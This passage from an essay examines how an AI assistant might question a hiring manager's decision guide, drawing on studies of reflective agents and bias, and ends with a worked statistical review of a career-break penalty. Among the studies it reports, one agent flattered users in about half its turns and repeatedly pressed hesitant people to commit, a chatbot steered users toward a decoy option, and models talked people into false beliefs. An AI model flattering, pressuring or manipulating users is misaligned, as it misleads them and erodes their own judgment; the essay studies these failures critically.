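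Questions are an especially good way to challenge the choice of goal, because no record can settle which goal is right. The assistant might ask what the manager means by a good hire, whether she would count someone as a success if they did excellent work for a year and then left, and whether she would accept the same standard if she were applying. If her answers conflict, she has something to think about without the assistant having proposed a goal of its own.

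Simply asking the manager what her guide leaves out may achieve little, because she would probably say that it covers everything important. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 people wrote about a major decision, such as whether to have children. The researchers measured how many kinds of consideration each person covered and how far they developed them. People thought their reflections were broader and deeper than the measurements showed.

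A follow-up study, *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent that looks for gaps in a person's thinking. The study recruited 128 people facing big life decisions. Each person first wrote down their thoughts alone. The agent sorted these into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience, then asked about the kind the person had covered least or asked them to expand on a point they had barely developed. A comparison agent used the same language model and had the same aims but kept no profile of what the person had covered.

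Of the people who used the profiling agent, 72% agreed that its questions helped them bring together "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% for the comparison agent. Similar shares (72% and 79%) agreed that the questions helped them elaborate. The comparison agent pushed everyone toward analytical language, while the profiling agent mostly left people's usual style unchanged. Participants didn't have to make a decision, so the study can't show whether either agent led to better decisions.

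Both agents had instructions not to introduce new viewpoints. That protects people from being steered, but it limits what they can discover through the questions. If asked about past experience, the manager might remember that a good colleague once struggled with a timed writing test. If she had no such memory, neutral questions would never lead her to the missing language cue, and the assistant would have to mention it. Ten of the 128 participants complained that the agent only asked questions or said they had also expected advice.

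### A trial of advice and reflection

BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) compares giving advice with prompting reflection. BIT, the Behavioural Insights Team, randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and US to four groups. One had no AI, one could click to consult a chatbot, and one saw the chatbot's advice by default. The last group's chatbot had instructions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. The table shows the size of four biases in each group, so lower numbers are better:

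| Bias | No AI | Optional advice | Default advice | Reflective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect: fewer people choose a cheap subscription once a poor-value option makes the expensive one look good | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
| Sunk costs: more people keep a worse meeting room if they have already paid for it | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: more people switch to a worse route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
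| Anchoring: a random number shifts people's typical estimate of daily US births | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Default advice greatly reduced three of the four biases but made the fourth, the decoy effect, worse. In BIT's own testing, the chatbot could correctly point out the decoy and then recommend the option it was meant to promote. Reflective advice didn't significantly change any of the four. It did make some people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, which fits the idea that questions improve coherence more readily than accuracy.

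Dropout makes these results less certain. In the group without AI, 6% left before the end, compared with 30% of those with default advice and 35% of those with reflective advice. BIT calculated that under worst-case assumptions about who left, some of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse. The benefits also didn't last. When everyone answered new questions about decoys and sunk costs without AI, the groups did equally well.

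### An agent that almost never challenged anyone

A model instructed to challenge people may not do so. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues (2026). Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an agent running GPT-4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent finished slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

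The agent's instructions in that study included asking "gently challenging follow-up questions", but it challenged people in 1.2% of its turns, and 55% of participants were never challenged in any session. In the other study, where the instructions didn't mention challenge, the rate was 1.1%. The agent also praised people in 52% of its turns, despite an instruction not to validate everything automatically. It did much better on a rule that can be checked by counting, keeping 72% of its replies to two sentences or fewer.

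The agent asked the average participant to settle on a goal, obstacle or plan about ten times. When someone declined to choose, it almost always asked again, and the commitments it then got were the weakest in the study. People who received more of these demands ended up with more doubt about their careers, even after the researchers adjusted for their doubt at the start (a standardized coefficient of 0.25). This was the only one of 32 such links that held up. Praise had no detectable link with how people fared.

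The agent made more demands of people who hesitated, so their indecision could have caused both the demands and the doubt. Doubt also isn't always bad, since someone with a mistaken plan should have some. But asking people again to choose pressures them to commit to the plan without giving them any new reason to doubt it.

Nepal and colleagues recommend asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer. They also suggest having a separate model write one counterpoint per session and logging each one it delivers, so the manager could see whether her assistant had raised any objections that month. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but she could check this in the log.

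### What HumanAgencyBench measures

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors they think support people's ability to shape their own lives. A language model wrote 500 user messages for each behavior, and another graded the models' answers by deducting points for faults.

| Behavior | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
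| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of a conventional benefit | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

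An assistant that reviews a framework needs several of these behaviors at once. It should correct the manager's false beliefs about people with career breaks but leave her values alone. The benchmark suggests that a model can be good at one of these behaviors and bad at another. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on value manipulation (25%). In that category, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model had to help without steering them toward the money. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation but the worst at deferring important decisions.

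The tests use single messages from simulated users, so they can't show how a model behaves over months with a real user. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some behaviors were already changing fast. Several of the newest models scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as targets, because people disagree about what agency requires.

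### Whether the assistant should have a view of its own

The results on value manipulation support the objection that challenge is a form of paternalism, because an assistant that keeps questioning someone's unusual goal may be replacing it with a conventional one. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note, tries to set limits that would prevent this. Under these limits, the assistant may have its own view of what is good for the user and for society. It should state disagreement directly, give its reason and move on, then help unless the request is harmful. It should describe a possible bias as one that anyone in the user's position might have. It should be more willing to question how the user is making a decision when the stakes are higher, and a useful test is whether the user would thank it, now or later.

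Lara (2021), by contrast, argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it aimed to increase their capacity to decide for themselves, instead of directly influencing what they do. On this view, an assistant that tells the manager her goal is wrong has failed even if it is right, because she hasn't worked it out herself.

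The evidence that such dialogue builds a lasting capacity is weak so far. BIT found no lasting benefit from either kind of advice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2026) followed 67 people who discussed news items with an AI over a month. The participants believed fewer false claims but did not become better at spotting them on their own. However, neither study tested the kind of assistant Lara has in mind.

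Forethought's approach seems better for rules, weights and cues, where the assistant may know something that the manager doesn't. If the assistant finds in the records that people with career breaks perform better than their scores predicted, it should tell her so rather than make her guess through a series of questions. Lara's approach seems better for goals, though even there questions aren't entirely neutral. An assistant that often asks about career breaks and never about commuting distance influences what she thinks about.

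The assistant's criticism can also reflect its own biases. The chatbot that promoted the expensive subscription presented its advice as a way to avoid a trap. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can talk people into false beliefs, so changing the manager's mind is no evidence that a challenge was sound. She can partly protect herself by requiring the assistant to say which part of her guide it is challenging and on what evidence. For example, she can check the claim "Your career-break penalty looks too large, given these eight hires," but "Your guide may be unfair" gives her nothing specific to check.

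### Fatigue and the off switch

People tire of being challenged, as doctors tire of alerts. In BIT's trial, more people dropped out when the AI required more effort, although the chatbot's slow responses probably contributed. If the assistant questioned every score, the manager would soon dismiss its questions without reading them. Limiting it to perhaps one challenge a week, aimed at the decisions most likely to be wrong, would make each challenge easier to take seriously.

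She may still switch challenges off, perhaps just when they have become uncomfortable. If the assistant refused to stop, it would be overriding her, and she could avoid the challenges anyway by scoring by hand. It seems better to let her silence questions about individual applicants but keep a yearly review that she agreed to in advance. She could cancel the review too, but she would have to do it deliberately, and the assistant could record that nobody had tested the guide since.

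### Reviewing the career-break penalty

Suppose the manager's first yearly review covers the career-break penalty. The assistant begins with the easiest checks. It finds that it wrongly recorded two people's parental leave as career breaks, and corrects their scores. The manager's reason for the penalty is that skills go out of date. If so, people with career breaks should do worse work than their marks for the work sample, interview and references would suggest, which she can test.

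Before anyone opens the performance records, she writes down which outcome will count and what result would change her mind. Otherwise, one bad hire after a career break could persuade her to keep the penalty. In BIT's test of outcome bias, participants knew that one route to the airport made drivers late 11% of the time and the other 15%, yet a single missed flight led many of them to prefer the worse route. For the outcome, she chooses performance reviews written after a year by people who don't know her score or whether the person had a break.

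If the penalty is right, people with breaks should perform about as well as the guide predicts, so $u$ should average about 0. If it is baseless, $u$ should average about 6. The assistant uses the guide's scores, not the ones she gave by hand. Some people got hired because she happened to score them too high that day, and using those scores would hide part of the gap. The assistant also checks that $u$ averages about 0 for people without breaks, since otherwise the guide may be too harsh on everyone.

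She has hired eight people with career breaks, and their reviews average 5 points above the guide's scores. Reviews vary by about 12 points around what each person deserves, so the standard error is $12/\sqrt{8}$, or about 4.2 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 13 points. The result is about twice as likely if the guide's penalty for career breaks is baseless as if it is right, which is hardly enough evidence to change a rule.

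The most useful missing outcomes are those of people with a break whom the guide scores from 64 to 69, because they would get the job without the penalty. She has several ways to obtain them or something close to them:

- Colleagues who don't penalize breaks may have hired such people already. The assistant can run her guide on their old applications and compare the scores with their reviews.
- She can hire a few applicants from this range by lottery. Choosing at random stops her from picking only the most impressive, so the results apply to the whole range. She has to give them the same training as everyone else.
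- She can pay everyone in the range to do a longer piece of work, which someone marks without seeing their CVs. This produces results within weeks for people she doesn't hire as well, but it measures only part of the job.
- She can ask rejected applicants how they have done since. This is the weakest source, because they work in different jobs and the successful ones are more likely to reply.

Suppose her colleagues' records add 14 people and the lottery adds 4, bringing the total to 26 with her own 8. Reviews of these 26 average 5.5 points above the guide's scores. The standard error falls to about 2.4, and the plausible range is now about 1 to 10 points. This result is about 15 times as likely if the penalty is baseless as if it is right. Suppose also that she began the review thinking the two equally likely and considered no other possibilities. She should now be about 94% sure that the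 penalty is baseless, so she removes it.

The records might also show that people with current skills do much better than their scores and people with outdated skills don't. If so, the guide has been using the break as a proxy for outdated skills and lacks a direct cue for them. Twenty-six people are too few to find out. She would need about 63 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference, so the assistant should record this as an open question and keep collecting reviews.

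If $u$ had averaged close to 0 across many hires, the penalty would have been accurate, and she would have had to decide whether to reject people for having raised a child or recovered from an illness. The assistant could have told her that dropping the penalty would mean making some hires who fall 1 to 6 points short of her standard, and asked whether she would accept that.
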